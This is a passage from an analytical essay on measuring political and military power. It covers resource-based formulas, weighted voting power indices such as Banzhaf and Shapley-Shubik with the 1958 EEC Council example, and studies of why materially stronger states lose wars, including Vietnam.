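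Ray Cline, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, published a formula for national power in 1975 that leaves out scope and domain. In Baldwin's account, Cline gave each country points for population and territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplied the sum by a figure for national strategy and will. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5, partly because Cline rated Soviet strategy at 0.8 and American strategy at only 0.3. Multiplying is an improvement on adding, since a country with no strategy and no will scores zero whatever its military capability. But Cline gave high marks for strategy to countries with clear plans for international aggrandizement, and Baldwin objects that Cline did not state until late in his book what he thought the United States should be trying to do. A reader also can't tell from these scores whether the Soviet Union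 was better placed to invade a neighbour or to win a vote at the United Nations.

Lukes applies the comparison with money to powers themselves. He imagines two government ministers, one who can push through a single policy and another who can win on several issues. He writes that the first minister lacks liquidity because what she can "buy" with her power is so restricted. He still thinks single-issue power can be extremely important, and mentions pressure groups such as Greenpeace. People may also disagree about where one issue ends and another begins, which makes it hard to count how many issues a minister has won on.

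Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, argued that political resources are more flexible than this, as did the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. According to Baldwin, they think power resources become more fungible as a state gets more of them, so power is more fungible for strong states than for weak ones. He replies that this confuses how much a state has with what a given amount can do. Rich people can buy more things than poor people, but a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's. The debate continued in a 1999 issue of *Security Studies*, which carried Baldwin's *Force, fungibility, and influence* followed by Art's *Force and fungibility reconsidered*.

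Baldwin is right about the dollar, but Art's claim about strong states could be true for a different reason. A small state may need every soldier it has on its own border, while a large state can spare some to station with an ally and ask for trade concessions in return. Past a certain size, then, a bigger army might bring influence over matters unrelated to war, even if each of its soldiers is no more fungible than a soldier in a small army.

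Whether armies win concessions is an empirical question, and the two sides would probably start from different presumptions. Baldwin proposes that analysts assume resources are specific to a situation until someone shows otherwise. He contrasts this with the approach of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two other scholars of international relations, who doubted that power is very fungible but still left it to the doubters to find the exceptions. He prefers his own presumption because, he says, students of international politics have often exaggerated fungibility and hardly ever exaggerated the importance of context. That may have been true of the field in 1979, but while it is a reason to correct a bias, it doesn't show how fungible an army is.

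### What it costs to use a power

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $12,000 to spend on persuading three town councils to build cycle paths. Ana is well known locally and needs to spend $4,000 on each council. Ben is a newcomer and needs to spend $10,000 on each. Ana can therefore win over all three councils, but Ben can win over only one. We would miss this difference if we listed the outcomes one at a time, because each of them can win over any single council. To compare their power properly, we have to list the *combinations* of outcomes that each can bring about.

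John Harsanyi, the economist whose list of resources Dowding adopted, proposed in 1962 that a measure of power should include the cost of using it. As Baldwin explains this view, an agent who can influence others at low cost has more power than one who can do so only at high cost. Listing combinations captures part of this idea, since money that Ben spends on one council is not available for the next, but it omits costs that don't come out of a budget, such as casualties. Suppose two governments can each retake an island, one without casualties and the other only by losing ten thousand soldiers. Most people would hesitate to call them equally powerful.

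Baldwin notes that some theorists also look at the burden on the other side, and see a sign of greater power in getting people to make large sacrifices than in getting them to make small ones. Even when people refuse to comply, an agent may be able to impose heavy losses on them for refusing, and some theorists count this as a kind of power too. The agent's own losses also depend on how it uses a resource. A bribe costs money when it works, whereas a threat usually requires little of its maker when it works but may be ruinous when it fails and the maker has to carry it out.

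Measuring power partly by what an agent must sacrifice to get a result raises a difficulty, because the size of the sacrifice depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose two rulers have identical armies, but one does not mind how many of his soldiers die. By his own reckoning he sacrifices less for the same victory, so a measure that used each ruler's own reckoning would give him more power. There is some reason to accept this, since his enemies may find his threats easier to believe. But a critic could reply that his indifference only makes him more willing to use the same power. It seems clearer to report separately what each ruler can do and what he would lose by doing it.

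Leaving the costs out altogether is a mistake. Baldwin criticizes several studies of the usefulness of military force for doing this, including Art's 1996 article. If a study records only what armies achieved, and not what they cost, a government cannot use it to judge whether a cheaper instrument would have done as well.

### When does a larger holding mean more power?

Baldwin doubts general measures of power, but he accepts that countries with a larger gross domestic product can probably influence more people on more issues, other things being equal. Those other things can be specified.

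Suppose that Carla has everything Dan has, and more. They are equally skilled and live in the same circumstances. Carla can get rid of anything she doesn't want at no cost, and nobody treats her differently because of her extra holdings. Then Carla has at least as much power as Dan, because she can bring about anything he can by setting aside her surplus and doing what he would do. This argument does not require weighting the resources or assuming that Carla can exchange one for another. But it does not prove that she has *more* power. If they run haulage firms with two drivers each, and Dan has ten lorries, Carla's eleventh lorry adds nothing to her power.

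Until about 1840, New Haven came close to meeting the condition that one side have more of everything. The small elite that ran the city had the highest social standing, the best education, the most wealth and the leading positions in religion, business and public life. Dahl calls this *cumulative* inequality, because people who had much more of one resource usually had more of almost all the others. An observer could have identified roughly who held power by counting almost any of these resources. Then industrialists took over the wealth, while the old families kept their education and standing, and the ex-plebes later won popularity and office. Great inequalities remained, but Dahl describes them as dispersed. Counting resources would no longer be enough to rank a manufacturer against a mayor, because the observer would also have to decide how to weigh wealth against office.

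Skill and circumstances seldom stay the same as holdings grow. A woman who runs four lorries well may be unable to run forty, since she would need to manage people she never meets. Rules also often treat people differently according to what they have. An extra 1,000 dollars of income can disqualify a family from a grant worth 5,000, leaving it with fewer choices than neighbours who earn slightly less.

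The assumption that unwanted holdings can be discarded without loss fits money quite well, and Baldwin observes that with purchasing power more is almost always better than less. He denies that this is true of political resources. Having nuclear weapons makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations, and the country can't set the weapons aside for the vote. A nation that stores up food for a seven-year famine may find it harder to refuse poor countries' requests for aid, because it can't truthfully say it has nothing to give.

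Baldwin aims these examples at military planners who argue that it is always prudent to prepare for the worst. They assume that a surplus does no harm if the worst never happens. That is roughly true of a household's savings, apart from what else the household could have done with the money, but not of a large nuclear arsenal, which may get in the way of everything its owner wants to do short of nuclear war.

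Finally, other people may react. Baldwin notes that a stockpile of arms that deters one country may trigger an arms race with another. Suppose that two rivals have 100 missiles each. One builds 50 more, and the other, alarmed, builds 100. The first country has 50 more missiles than before, but it has gone from equality to a ratio of three to four. A relational measure like Dowding's would record this change after it happened. Knowing in advance whether the extra missiles would add to the country's power would require predicting the rival's response.

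People can sometimes avoid the reaction by hiding the resource. A rich man who wants to buy a carpet cheaply can leave his car round the corner and arrive on foot, because his money is just as useful if the seller doesn't know about it until he pays. A government can't do the same with weapons it wants for deterrence, because they deter only those who know about them.

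## Why is a share of the votes not a share of the power?

The gap between a resource and the power it gives is usually hard to measure, because it depends on skill, what people lose by using the resource, and how others react. Voting under a fixed rule is an exception. If we know how many votes each member of a council has and how many a proposal needs, we can work out exactly who can change the result.

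A *weighted voting game* has a list of voters, the number of votes each one holds (their *weight*) and a *quota*, which is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. Each voter casts all their votes for a proposal or all against it. A *coalition* is any set of voters who might vote yes together, whether or not they have made a deal, and it wins if their weights add up to at least the quota. A voter is *decisive* in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without them. A voter who is never decisive is a *dummy*.

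### Fifty, forty-nine and one

Suppose three parties, A, B and C, have 50, 49 and 1 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a bill needs 51 votes. A can pass a bill with B's help (99 votes), with C's help (51) or with both (100). B and C can't pass one without A, because together they have only 50 votes.

To calculate the *Banzhaf index*, we count the winning coalitions in which each voter is decisive. A is decisive in all three winning coalitions. B is decisive only in the coalition of A and B, because if all three parties vote yes, the bill would pass without B. Likewise, C is decisive only in the coalition of A and C. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so A has three fifths of the power and B and C have one fifth each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because A needs one of them to pass a bill and either is enough.

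Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954, based on the orders in which parties can declare their support. The *pivotal* party is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota, and a party's *Shapley-Shubik index* is the fraction of all orders in which it is pivotal. Three parties can declare in six orders. If A goes first, the next party is pivotal, which is B in one order and C in the other. A is pivotal in the remaining four. The index is therefore two thirds for A and one sixth each for B and C.

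The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices use the same decisive positions but weight them differently. The Banzhaf index gives every coalition the same weight, whatever its size. The Shapley–Shubik index weights each decisive position by the number of orderings in which the coalition's other members declare before the decisive voter and everyone else declares afterwards. For a winning coalition of *s* members among *n* voters, there are (*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)! such orderings, where 3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1. A has three times as much power as B on the Banzhaf index and four times as much on the Shapley–Shubik index, but on both indices B's 48 extra votes give it no advantage over C.

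### Luxembourg's one vote

In 1958 the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, had six members. When its Council used weighted voting, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. West Germany had only 4 times as many votes as Luxembourg but roughly 160 times its population, according to *Voting power*, an article on the website Numbers and Shapes. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other states voting yes had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because all the other weights were even. Luxembourg was therefore a dummy, meaning a member whose vote can never change the result.

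We can leave the sixth state out of the count, since including it would double every count without changing the shares. A coalition of the other five wins if it contains all three large states, or two large states and both middle ones. Of the seven such coalitions, each large state is decisive in five and each middle state in three, which makes 21 decisive positions. The last column of the table shows what the Banzhaf shares would have been with the same votes and a quota of 11.

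| State | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf share | Shapley-Shubik index | Banzhaf share with a quota of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 5/21 (23.8%) | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 3/21 (14.3%) | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 11.1% |

The share of votes is an almost exact measure of power for the large states, a little low for the middle ones and completely wrong for Luxembourg. If the quota had been 11, Luxembourg would have had as much power as Belgium, which had twice as many votes.

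Luxembourg could also have gained power if a seventh state had joined with one vote and the quota had stayed at 12. If only two large states, one middle state and the newcomer had voted yes, they would have had 11 votes, so Luxembourg's vote would have been decisive. Luxembourg would have gained some power where it previously had none, even though its share of the votes would have fallen from one in 17 to one in 18.

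### When a count of votes is good enough

People noticed the problem long before anyone had an index of voting power. At the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, Luther Martin, a delegate from Maryland, worried that the large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, credit him with exposing the fallacy of equating voting power with weight. But when they calculated the Banzhaf index for the thirteen blocs, which would have had between 1 and 10 votes each, they found that power would have been almost exactly proportional to votes.

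Lionel Penrose published the first scientific measure of voting power in 1946. His later work implies that as a body grows, with every voter holding only a small part of the total, the ratio between two voters' power approaches the ratio between their votes. Felsenthal and Machover found his proof faulty, but say the result holds in many cases. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) reports a similar result for the Shapley-Shubik index. A small voter's index tends to be close to its share of the votes over a wide range of quotas from one half upwards. Votes are therefore most likely to be a poor guide to power in a small body with a few large voters, like the Council of 1958.

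### Banzhaf and the county boards

In the early 1960s the US Supreme Court ruled that one person's vote in an election should be worth as much as another's, as far as possible. This was a problem for many counties in New York, where every town had one supervisor on the county board whatever its population. Some counties proposed to keep the supervisors but give each one votes in proportion to their town's population.

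John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, attacked this solution in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). He argued that a legislator's power depends on the number of situations in which he can determine the outcome, not on how many votes he casts. In Nassau County, six board members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. If a measure needed 16 of the 30 votes, any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it. The other three were dummies, members whose votes could never change the outcome, because even together with a 9-vote member they had only 14 votes.

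There is some doubt about whether the Nassau County board required 16 votes or 19. With a quota of 19, every member would sometimes have been decisive, and the member with 3 votes would have had as much power as the member with 7. Which members were powerless, if any, therefore depends on the quota as well as the votes each member had.

New York's highest court adopted Banzhaf's test two years later. In Washington County, where the towns ranged from 426 to 11,012 people, the board had proposed one vote for every 279 residents. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, Chief Judge Fuld (1967) explained that a legislator with 60% of the votes would have all the voting power on any matter decided by a simple majority. The court required the counties to show, by computer analysis, that each member's chance of casting a decisive vote roughly matched the share of the population the member represented.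 Fuld distinguished this voting power from influence over colleagues, which might come from expertise, wealth or a reputation for honesty. The constitution did not require that influence to be equal.

Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, then calculated that in presidential elections a voter in New York State had 3.312 times the voting power of a citizen elsewhere in the country. A single voter is less likely to swing a large state than a small one, but a large state is so much more likely to swing the election that its voters have more voting power overall. Many people had believed that the Electoral College instead favoured residents of small states, which have more electoral votes per head.

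This calculation treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Francis Tuerlinckx objected in 2002 that models based on how people actually vote give different results. Banzhaf had already acknowledged that a Republican in a solidly Democratic state might well have much less actual ability to affect an election, but he said he was measuring the power inherent in the rules. He thought only inequalities built into the rules mattered to whether a voting system was fair.

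### Influence or a share of the prize?

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two main indices grew out of different ideas of power. Penrose and Banzhaf were interested in *influence*, a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. Shapley and Shubik started from a theory of how players divide winnings, so their index originally estimated a voter's expected share of a fixed *prize*. The idea of a prize suits parties dividing up cabinet posts, but it fits badly when a council votes on a treaty, which may benefit or harm everyone, including those who voted against it.

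The total influence of a committee's members is not fixed. Suppose a committee of three needs a unanimous vote to pass a proposal, and each member votes by tossing a coin. Each member is decisive when both the others vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time. Now add a fourth member and require three votes out of four. Each original member is decisive when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which happens three eighths of the time. Each of them has more power than before, although their share of the power has fallen from a third to a quarter. It can therefore also be a mistake to infer how much power someone has from their share of it.

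We can avoid it by dividing a voter's decisive positions by the number of ways everyone else could vote, instead of by the total of decisive positions for all voters. In the parliament with 50, 49 and 1 seats, this gives A three quarters and B and C a quarter each. These are the probabilities that each party's vote will be decisive if the others vote by tossing coins, and they need not add up to one.

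The Shapley-Shubik index can also be interpreted as a voter's probability of being decisive, but under a different assumption about how people vote. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) cites results by Philip Straffin showing that this probability equals the Banzhaf index if voters are independent, and the Shapley-Shubik index if they are homogeneous. Homogeneous voters have the same unknown probability of voting yes, so a popular proposal tends to attract all of them. The choice between the indices depends partly on whether we expect voters to respond similarly to proposals.

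Others doubt that power consists only in being decisive. If all three members of a committee vote yes when two would have been enough, none of them is decisive, although together they passed the proposal. In *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) defend a measure that also credits voters for partial efficacy.

### Should an index take account of preferences?

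Suppose C, the party with one seat, agrees with A about everything. Then any bill A supports has 51 votes, and any bill A opposes fails, so B's 49 votes never matter. The Banzhaf index still gives B a fifth of the power. Several political scientists and economists have concluded that a useful measure must account for what the players want.

Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén illustrated this with a game that has the same winning coalitions as our parliament. A needs one partner and can make either of the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. B and C both prefer a tiny share of the spoils to nothing, so whichever of them A approaches will accept one. Napel and Widgrén inferred that B and C are more or less powerless, whatever the classical indices imply.

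Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler rejected this reasoning in a chapter of Braham's *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (2004). They argued that a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's preferences. If Robinson Crusoe has a recording of a Wagner opera on his island but hates Wagner, he will not watch it, but he is able to. Similarly, B can refuse A's offer even if B never would. Anyone who says that B lacks this power because it has no inclination to refuse commits the exercise fallacy. On their view, power depends on the game form (the rules without the preferences), not on how anyone plays.

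Napel and Widgrén (2005) reply to Braham and Holler in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*. They argue that what a player can bring about depends on what others will do, which depends on what those others want. Braham and Holler had expressly set this question aside, so it is not really a point against them. But Napel and Widgrén add that a player's own preferences also matter, because others respond to those preferences. In their example, how much the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi could buy with his oil money depended on what sellers thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and engineering parts.

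This example doesn't quite support their point. Gaddafi could have bought the chemicals if he had wanted weapons but convinced everyone that he wanted fertilizer, and he could not have bought them if he had wanted fertilizer but nobody believed him. The sellers' beliefs about his preferences limited his power, and those beliefs were part of his circumstances. But such beliefs are often roughly correct, so an analyst who ignores a dictator's aims will probably misjudge what others will let him do.

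Napel and Widgrén make a stronger point about phobias. Braham and Holler allow that if a phobia makes an action impossible for someone, we should remove that action from the person's options. But there is no sharp line between a phobia of lifts and a strong dislike of them. Napel and Widgrén therefore prefer to weight each situation by how likely it is, instead of counting it fully or not at all. This seems sensible for predicting events, but it is less clearly a measure of power, because a president who will almost certainly never use his veto still has one.

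The argument about A's offer also confuses influence with the prize. B's weak bargaining position means that it can't get much in exchange for its votes, but those votes still decide whether a bill passes when A is in favour and C is against.

Some preference-based measures are more vulnerable to the objection. In *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) defend an index they proposed earlier, which includes the players' preferences and strategies. Napel and Widgrén themselves consider it problematic that this index treats a player's average satisfaction with the outcomes as power. A citizen without a vote may be satisfied if the majority happens to want what she wants.

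*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) combines the two approaches by holding everyone else's preferences fixed, varying the agent's own, and listing the outcomes that result. If A and C both support a bill, B's list contains only "pass", whatever B wants. If A supports it and C opposes it, the list contains "pass" and "fail". Averaging the length of this list over all the preferences that others might have recovers the classical indices. The method distinguishes being unwilling from being unable, and still takes account of real political alignments. However, it applies only to rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Basteck and Lojkine leave to future work the cases in which other players change their strategies in response, which are the cases that most concern Napel and Widgrén.

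Braham and Holler take their notion of power as a "generic ability" from Morriss, but his distinction between ability and ableness suggests that both kinds of measure are useful. An index based on the rules alone covers every way the others might vote, so it is closer to ability, while a measure that holds the others' actual preferences fixed is closer to ableness. Morriss thinks political power is usually ableness, which favours the preference-based measure for finding out what B can do in this parliament. People drafting a constitution need the rules-based index, because they don't know who will hold the seats in thirty years.

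A note to *Power, Capability and Ableness* extends Dowding's idea of luck to the preferences that make some coalitions more likely than others, so he would call B unlucky.

### Votes as vehicles

Luxembourg is a counterexample to the claim that a voter's power can be inferred from the number of votes it holds. But the case also supports Dowding's relational defence of resources, because the six states' weights and the quota together determine each state's formal power. We can tell from these alone that Luxembourg was a dummy, without knowing anything about its skill or determination.

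As in the auction, though, most of the inputs to the calculation did not belong to the agent whose power it measures. Someone who wanted to increase Luxembourg's power would have done better to change the quota to 11 than to look for something Luxembourg lacked.

The calculation also covers only *formal* power, the power that comes from casting votes under the rules. A minister from Luxembourg might have changed the result by persuading Belgium to change its vote, even though Luxembourg's own vote could not change it. To estimate that kind of power, we would need to know how persuasive the minister was and what Belgium wanted, and a table of voting weights includes neither.

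## Do counts of military and economic resources predict who wins wars?

No rule sets how many soldiers or tonnes of steel are enough to win a war in the way that a voting rule sets how many votes are enough to pass a proposal. Anyone who infers a country's military power from its resources is therefore making an empirical assumption, which political scientists have tested on two centuries of wars.

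### An index of national capability

Baldwin describes an "elements of national power" tradition, in which writers identify a state's power with its population, territory, wealth and armed forces. Cline's formula belongs to this tradition, whose best-known product is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). According to *Multi and Double Variable Evaluations for Measuring State Capability* (2024), J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced the index's data in the early 1970s.

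The index has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending, and military personnel. A country's CINC score for a given year is the plain average of its shares of the world total for each component.

Suppose one country has 20% of the world's people, 15% of its city dwellers, 18% of its soldiers, 10% of its steel output, 10% of its energy use and 5% of its military spending. Its score is the average of these shares, 13%. Another country's shares, in the same order, are 4%, 6%, 4%, 12%, 16% and 30%, so its score is 12%. The first country ranks higher, although the second spends six times as much on its armed forces.

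A country's CINC score falls when other countries grow, so the index is partly a relational measure of the kind Dowding wants. But it compares each country with the whole world rather than with its enemy in a given war. It also omits training, weapon quality, terrain and allies.

If CINC mismeasures power, changing its weights probably wouldn't help much. According to an essay in *The American Interest* (2009), a RAND study for the US Army found that complex formulas with many variables almost always rank countries in the same order as a single variable, such as GDP or energy consumption. Most other indices also add up what countries have, so they would have the same errors.

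### Two centuries of lopsided wars

If resources decide wars, this should be clearest when one side has far more of them. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) tested this on wars since 1800 that caused an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's "material power" by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept only the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

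Multiplying population by number of soldiers exaggerates the gap between the two sides. A side with just over three times its enemy's population and just over three times its soldiers counts as ten times as powerful, or five times after halving.

Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same title gives the results for 200 such wars. The strong side won 71.5% of them, but its advantage shrank over time.

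| Period | Wars | Wars the strong side won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 30 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 62 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 28 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 21 | 48.8% |

These figures depend on what counts as winning. In the 2001 article, Arreguín-Toft coded stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so some of the weak side's victories were draws. The figures also depend on when the count stops. The table covers 198 wars, of which the strong side won 141. An overall rate of 71.5% means 143 wins out of 200, so the two wars missing from the table, in Afghanistan and Iraq, must both have been counted as American victories, although the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

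Arreguín-Toft thinks the two sides' strategies explain the results better than their resources do. *Direct* strategies aim to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, usually by attacking its armed forces, while *indirect* strategies aim to destroy its will to fight. The indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare for a defender and, for an attacker, what he calls "barbarism", the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly through violence against civilians. When both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the strong side's advantage, so it should win quickly. When the approaches differ, the war drags on and the strong side's public, which expected an easy victory, loses patience.

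In the 2001 data, the strong side won 76% of wars where the two sides' approaches matched, and the weak side won 63% of wars where they differed. Matched wars lasted 2.7 years on average and mismatched ones 4.9 years, as the theory predicts.

This finding is weaker evidence against resource counts than it looks, because the two sides' strategies differed in few of the wars. Adrien Schu's 2013 review for the French Ministry of Defence reproduces the book's figures, which include 151 wars with matching strategies and only 22 with differing ones. Someone who always bet on the side with more resources would have been right about 124 of these 173 wars. Someone who bet on the weak side whenever the strategies differed would have been right about 130, only six more, and would have had to know the strategies before each war ended.

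Strategy also explains little of the trend. Mismatched wars rose from about 6% of the total in the early nineteenth century to 22% after 1950. Since the strong side's success rate was about 40 points lower in mismatched wars, this shift would have cut its overall rate by only about 7 points, but the rate actually fell by 39. Schu points out that weak sides also did better in matched wars, winning 7% of them in 1800–1849 and 32% in 1950–2003, so something else must have changed. Arreguín-Toft considers the spread of modern small arms and the rise of nationalism, which may have made occupation harder, but he prefers his own explanation.

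### How armies use what they have

Biddle (2006) writes in *Military Power* that the standard measures of capability are "no better than coin flips at predicting real military outcomes". This is compatible with a 71.5% success rate in Arreguín-Toft's wars, because those were all lopsided. A measure can be reliable when one side has ten times the resources of the other but useless when it has only a third more.

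Biddle's explanation is *force employment*, the doctrine and tactics by which armies use their weapons and troops. By 1914 firepower had become so deadly that soldiers who advanced in large groups across open ground were likely to die. By 1918 armies had responded with what he calls the *modern system*. Troops disperse, use cover and concealment, and move in small independent units while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Commanders hold reserves and defend in depth, so that a breakthrough at one point doesn't lose the whole front.

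An army that has mastered this system is much less exposed to its enemy's weapons, however advanced they are, while an army that hasn't may lose its soldiers before their numbers can make a difference. Extra troops can therefore be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how both sides fight. Biddle thinks a count of equipment would overrate the Iraqi army of 1991, which was well equipped but badly handled, and underrate the North Vietnamese army of 1965–72, which was the reverse.

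Before the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, experts testified to Congress about how many Americans would be killed or wounded. Even the closest estimate was more than double the actual figure, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were over 200 times too high. The experts could count Iraq's tanks, but a tank is an easy target if its crew has not prepared a proper position.

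To test his theory, Biddle looked for battles in which the usual theories should have done well. In March 1918 technology and numbers strongly favoured the defenders, yet a German offensive succeeded. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, technology and numbers strongly favoured the Allied attackers in Normandy, yet the German defence held. Biddle's theory predicted both results. He also ran statistical tests on three databases, but none recorded force employment, so he had to use indirect indicators of it.

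Kugler, in a 2005 review of *Military Power*, interprets Biddle as giving force employment as big a role as the size of the forces and the sophistication of their technology. On that reading, resources still matter. Biddle limits his theory to conventional fighting over territory and excludes guerrilla warfare. He notes that 40 of the 46 wars between states in the twentieth century were mainly of the kind he studies, but many of Arreguín-Toft's wars were colonial campaigns and rebellions.

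Force employment is a conversion factor, in the terms used for Sen's bicycle. Governments can't simply decide to acquire it, as they can with most skills. Biddle says the modern system is extremely complex and requires painful political and social trade-offs. For instance, a dictator who fears a coup may not want junior officers used to acting on their own initiative. An army in that position lacks a power one would expect from its equipment.

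### Subtracting what a country needs for itself

The political scientist Michael Beckley defends resource counts but counts different resources. *The Wilson Quarterly* (2010) reports his early finding that income per head was the best single predictor of who won in 381 battles since 1900. This suggests that some of the skill Biddle describes comes with wealth, perhaps because rich countries can afford to educate and train their soldiers. If so, a purely economic figure can be good evidence about skill without measuring it directly.

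In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley argues that GDP and CINC exaggerate the power of poor countries with large populations because they are *gross* measures, which count everything a country has or produces without deducting what it must spend on policing, protecting and providing for its people. A country of a billion farmers may produce as much as a small industrial country, but its people eat most of what they grow, leaving the government little to spend on a navy.

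Nobody has good figures for these costs over two centuries, so Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head as a shortcut. If one country has a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year, and another has 100 million who each produce $20,000, both have a GDP of $2 trillion, but the second scores ten times as high.

The formula is the same as squaring GDP and dividing by population, so an extra person raises a country's score only if that person produces more than half the average income. A country of 100 people who each produce 10 units has a GDP of 1,000 and a score of 10,000. If 100 poorer people join it, each producing 2 units, GDP rises to 1,200 but GDP per head falls to 6, so the score drops to 7,200. It makes sense that extra people can be a burden, because a country can't set aside citizens it has no use for. But nothing in economics or military history shows that the burden begins at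 exactly half the average income. The formula is a rough correction, and we should judge it by how well it predicts outcomes.

Beckley found that it predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than the gross measures did. It also improved the statistical fit of most of the recent studies in which he substituted it for the usual indicators.

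Arreguín-Toft's own list of cases gives Beckley some support, because at least some of its "weak" victors were weak only because of how Arreguín-Toft counted. He lists the Second Opium War of 1856–60 and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 as defeats for the strong side. China lost both wars, so he must have counted it as the strong side because it had so many people and soldiers. He also codes both as matched wars, which the strong side should have won according to his theory. But few people would be puzzled that Britain and France, with their steamships and modern guns, beat a poor agrarian empire.

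### Vietnam

No such correction explains the outcome in Vietnam, since the United States was also far richer than its enemy. In 1965 it had about 194 million people to North Vietnam's 19 million, and 2.5 million in its armed forces to the North's 256,000. Arreguín-Toft's measure multiplies these two advantages of about ten to one, making the United States a hundred times as powerful, or fifty times after halving the American figure. With allies included, he puts the ratio at 53 to 1. Yet American forces withdrew in 1973 without having achieved their goal of a viable, independent and noncommunist South Vietnam.

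Lukes cites this war as evidence against equating power with resources. But the American failure has at least four possible explanations, and they have different implications for how much power the United States had.

One explanation is that the Americans lacked skill in fighting guerrillas. The US Army had trained for a land battle in Europe. Against guerrillas who avoided battle, it relied on artillery and air strikes, which killed many civilians and turned potential allies against it. The US Marines did better in the northern mountains, where they paired combat platoons with local villagers and secured one village at a time, but this was slow. An army can learn a new way of fighting, but until it does, its lack of skill is a real lack of power.

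Others blame a lack of will. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because their opponents' survival is at stake and their own isn't. Arreguín-Toft says American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but the war continued for another four years while public opinion at home turned against it. Schu thinks this case supports Mack better than Arreguín-Toft, since if the North had lost the military contest, the two sides' will to continue must have settled the outcome. Arreguín-Toft answers that will becomes decisive only when victory takes longer than people expected, and that the guerrilla strategy caused the delay.

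Whether a lack of will is a lack of power depends on whose power we mean. The American people as a whole could have gone on fighting in Vietnam but chose not to, so they had power they didn't use. President Nixon, however, faced voters and a Congress who wanted the war to end, and their opposition limited what he could do, just as the jungle did. The North Vietnamese leaders understood this and were prepared to wait for American opinion to force him out.

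A third explanation is that the United States limited the means it used. Its leaders feared that more force would bring China into the war and might lead to a third world war. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded in 1967 that bombing the North until it gave up would have meant virtual genocide. The United States certainly had the power to destroy North Vietnam, as one could correctly infer from its arsenal, but it did not use that power. Its leaders wanted to save South Vietnam and avoid a war with China. Like Ben with his town councils, they may have been able to do either but not both.

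Finally, the United States may have had an aim that no army could achieve. American troops could clear guerrillas from a district but could not make the South Vietnamese government honest. When the Americans and their allies moved villagers into fortified hamlets, corrupt officials often stole the money and supplies meant for them, and many villagers went over to the guerrillas. Even the Marines' success drew attention to the government's failure to protect its own citizens. *How the Strong Lose Wars*, a study of asymmetric conflicts between 1990 and 2008, separates transformative goals from non-transformative ones for a similar reason. If the goal was to transform South Vietnam's politics, the United States lacked the power to reach it, and more bombers would not have changed that.

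The last explanation seems to me the most damaging to resource counts, but it tells against only some uses of them.

In Iraq, the American advantage in equipment was a much better guide to the invasion than to the occupation. In 2003 American forces defeated the Iraqi army and overthrew Saddam Hussein's government within weeks, as a comparison of the two armies would have suggested. They then faced an insurgency that they could not suppress with the same tanks and aircraft. In *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys* (2007), Arreguín-Toft predicted that the insurgents would probably win, but they never took over the Iraqi state.

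### The wars that nobody fought

The side with more resources won 143 of the 200 wars in Arreguín-Toft's data, while random guessing would have picked the winner in about 100. He says that relative material power alone explains a majority of the outcomes since 1800. Relative resources are a useful predictor, though they did no better than chance in the wars after 1950.

An analyst can use such a predictor without committing the vehicle fallacy. Arreguín-Toft calls his measure an "imperfect but quantifiable proxy for power", so he distinguishes it from power itself. He chose it because nobody can count leadership or luck in advance. An analyst commits the fallacy by treating the proxy as power itself and then finding it paradoxical that the "weak" can win. North Vietnam, for example, had fewer resources than the United States but was able to outlast it.

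The proxy also has to cover the right resources. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had more than three times Ukraine's population and a far larger military budget, but it failed to take Kyiv, partly because of Ukrainian resistance and its own mistakes. As the war went on, other countries sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money, so comparing only the two states' own resources became steadily less informative.

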